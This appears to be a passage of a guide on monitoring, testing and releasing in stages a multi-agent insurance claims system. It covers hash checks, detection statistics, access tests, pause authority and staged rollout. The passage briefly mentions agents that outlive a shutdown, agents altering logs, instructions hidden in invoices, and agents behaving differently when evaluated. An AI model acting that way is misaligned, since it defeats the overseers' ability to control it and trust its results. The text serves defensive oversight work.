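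A program can catch every corrupted handoff by comparing hashes of the sent and received records, but this comparison won't reveal that the document was the wrong one, because the document reader did send the figure $6,200.

The orphaned-helper test checks whether shutting down one agent also shuts down the agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to them. In case that fails, they also recommend limiting each agent's lifetime and the number of agents running at once.

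When the log stream stops, the insurer must decide whether the payer should keep sending money while nobody can see its records. Stopping the payer for an hour would delay about 380 payments. The Five Eyes agencies recommend systems that stop and ask a person in uncertain situations, which favours stopping the payer. During the same exercise, a stand-in agent can try to delete a log entry to check that the agents can't alter the logs.

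Past faults can suggest further tests. Shah and colleagues traced half of the faults they studied to mismatched data formats and changes in outside software, so the insurer could rename one field in a handoff and update one software package. It could also let a login expire mid-task, since the study strongly linked authentication failures to poor handling of expired credentials. These faults come from popular open-source projects, so the insurer's own bug reports would be a better guide once it has some.

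Access rights should also be tested. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested a property company's agents using seven user accounts and four areas of data. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirect questions, such as asking about a hotel's revenue as a property user. The insurer could run a similar test by asking about one customer's claim from another customer's account.

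### What 30 detections in 30 trials prove

Suppose the payer holds all 30 claims with a corrupted handoff. If the monitoring misses a share p of such faults and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 detections in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

So a perfect score still allows a true miss rate of nearly 10%. More trials lower the limit slowly:

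| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15%. If the team adjusts the monitoring after a miss and starts again until it gets a perfect score, it should report every attempt, because the final score will be misleading if the adjustments didn't help. A monitor that misses 10% of faults has a 4% chance of passing any one set of 30, and about a 35% chance of passing at least one of ten sets.

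Whether 9.5% is good enough depends on how common the fault is. If the payer's log stream breaks twice a year, the monitoring would miss about one break every five years. If the agents mishandle 50 claims a day, it would miss nearly five of them each day. The insurer should therefore use most of its trials to test wrong payments.

The trials also have to differ. A rule that compares hashes will catch the same altered record every time, so repeating that trial adds almost no information. The team should vary the claim, the field and the time of day. Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of fault in the drill. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which could make sandbox results look better than live performance.

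Tests for judgement errors need a pass mark somewhat below the expected catch rate. The insurer expects its monitor to catch 80% of wrong claims, but a monitor with that catch rate would fail a test requiring it to catch 80 out of 100 wrong claims about 44% of the time. With a pass mark of 72, it would pass about 98% of the time, while a monitor that catches only 60% would pass about 1% of the time.

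### Can an outsider explain the fault?

The investigator should come from outside the team, because the people who built the system can fill gaps in the records from memory. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished tasks and measuring their accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs and confidence.

For the corrupted handoff, a complete answer would name the handoff where the amount changed, the original amount, every affected claim and the last moment someone could have stopped the payment. The insurer might require eight complete answers out of ten, with an hour for each case. In one of the ten, the team should remove the crucial record, which makes "the cause can't be determined" the correct answer. When an investigator fails, the team can check whether the records lacked a field or a link and add whatever was missing before launch.

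### Releasing the system in stages

In a staged release, the new system first handles a small share of real work while the old process handles the rest. The insurer could plan its release like this:

| Share of claims | Claims a day | What people check | Condition for expanding after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Every claim before payment | At most 20 wrong claims in 3,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Flagged claims and a random 100 a day | At most 20 wrong in the random 3,000; no flagged claim waits more than a day |
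| 50% | 5,000 | The same | The same, with response times on target at the higher load |
| 100% | 10,000 | The same | – |

Finding at most 20 errors in 3,000 claims would show, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below 1%. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would pass this test about 92% of the time. At the 1% stage, two or three people could check every claim, which would take about 17 hours a day in total at ten minutes per claim.

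This stage also provides the first baseline from real claims, though a rough one. Only five of the day's 100 claims are slower than the 95th percentile, so the percentile will vary a lot from day to day. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 3,000. The team should freeze a new baseline at each stage, since a heavier load can change response times.

Limiting harm can conflict with collecting a useful baseline. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, more secure tools and lower-risk systems. If the insurer starts with small leak claims, little can go wrong, but the baseline won't apply to roof claims. Once the small claims go well, the insurer can add a random sample of other claim types while people still check every payment.

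Huo and colleagues advise keeping the traces for at least the length of the planned release. The insurer's three stages take 90 days, so a plan to delete full text after 30 days would have to change.

The insurer should also decide who may pause the system. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or switch to manual work. The insurer could let any reviewer or engineer on call pause payments without asking a manager, but require both the claims department and the engineering team to approve a restart. Waiting too long to pause can lose money that the insurer won't get back, which is worse than delaying some payments unnecessarily. The drill should include a pause, and the team should count the payments that still go out after someone gives the order.

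Later changes can invalidate the drill's results. IMDA recommends defining which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a changed tool or a decline in performance, with lighter reviews for minor changes. A small change to a prompt might require only the wrong-document test, while a new model for the document reader would justify going back to 10% of claims.

### How much monitoring has to come first?

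The Five Eyes agencies want monitoring in place before deployment, and Huo and colleagues put trace capture first on their checklist. Boston and colleagues also argue for monitoring agents before the agents are reliable. The main objection is that useful baselines come only from real use. IMDA notes that some multi-agent failures may appear only over time and under realistic conditions.

A limited release can come before complete monitoring, as it did at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. According to IMDA, GovTech began giving coding agents to its own developers in October 2025, after testing for common failures and attacks. The agents were only for lower-risk systems and had no connections to outside tools through MCP. GovTech began setting up central logging and monitoring during this first phase, and later prepared to extend the agents to other agencies and then to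 contractors. IMDA's account doesn't establish how many failures went unrecorded before monitoring was complete.

If, for illustration, the agents save $2 on each of 300,000 claims a month, delaying the release by a month costs the insurer $600,000 in lost savings. Using the agents on 1% of claims during that month recovers only $6,000 at most, but it gives the insurer a month of real data that a sandbox can't provide.

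An unrecorded failure can cost more. Suppose a fault at full volume causes 60 wrong payments a day, with an average loss of $500. If the team would find it from the records after 10 days, but an auditor would find it only after 35 days without them, the extra 25 days cost $750,000. Delaying launch by a week to set up full recording would cost $140,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 19%. If the system handled only 1% of claims, people would probably stop most of the wrong payments, but without records the team couldn't find the cause and would have no baseline from that month.

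These costs suggest that full recording, a tested way to pause the system, and alarms that go off when recording stops should all be in place before the first real claim. Alarms that depend on knowing what normal behaviour looks like can wait until the first weeks of limited use. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend a phased release, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks.

Another option is to use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues recommend considering a fixed workflow, in which a program sets the steps and calls a model only where needed. The Five Eyes agencies also suggest considering whether a low-value process is necessary at all. The payer is the obvious agent to replace first, because sending an approved amount to a known account needs no judgement. An ordinary program can do that without getting stuck in a planning loop or following an instruction hidden in an invoice.

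A fixed workflow wouldn't prevent the mistake in the leak claim, because a single model call can also take the price from the quote. The insurer would still need to record that call's input and output. It would also need people for claims that don't fit the fixed steps. If those were 15% of all claims, the insurer would lose $3,000 a day in savings.

Narrowing the task may also speed up approval. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past experiments because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise. The usual response is to restrict what the agents can do. That seems acceptable for routine home claims, but a fixed workflow would probably miss too much in investigations of suspected fraud, where each finding determines the next step.
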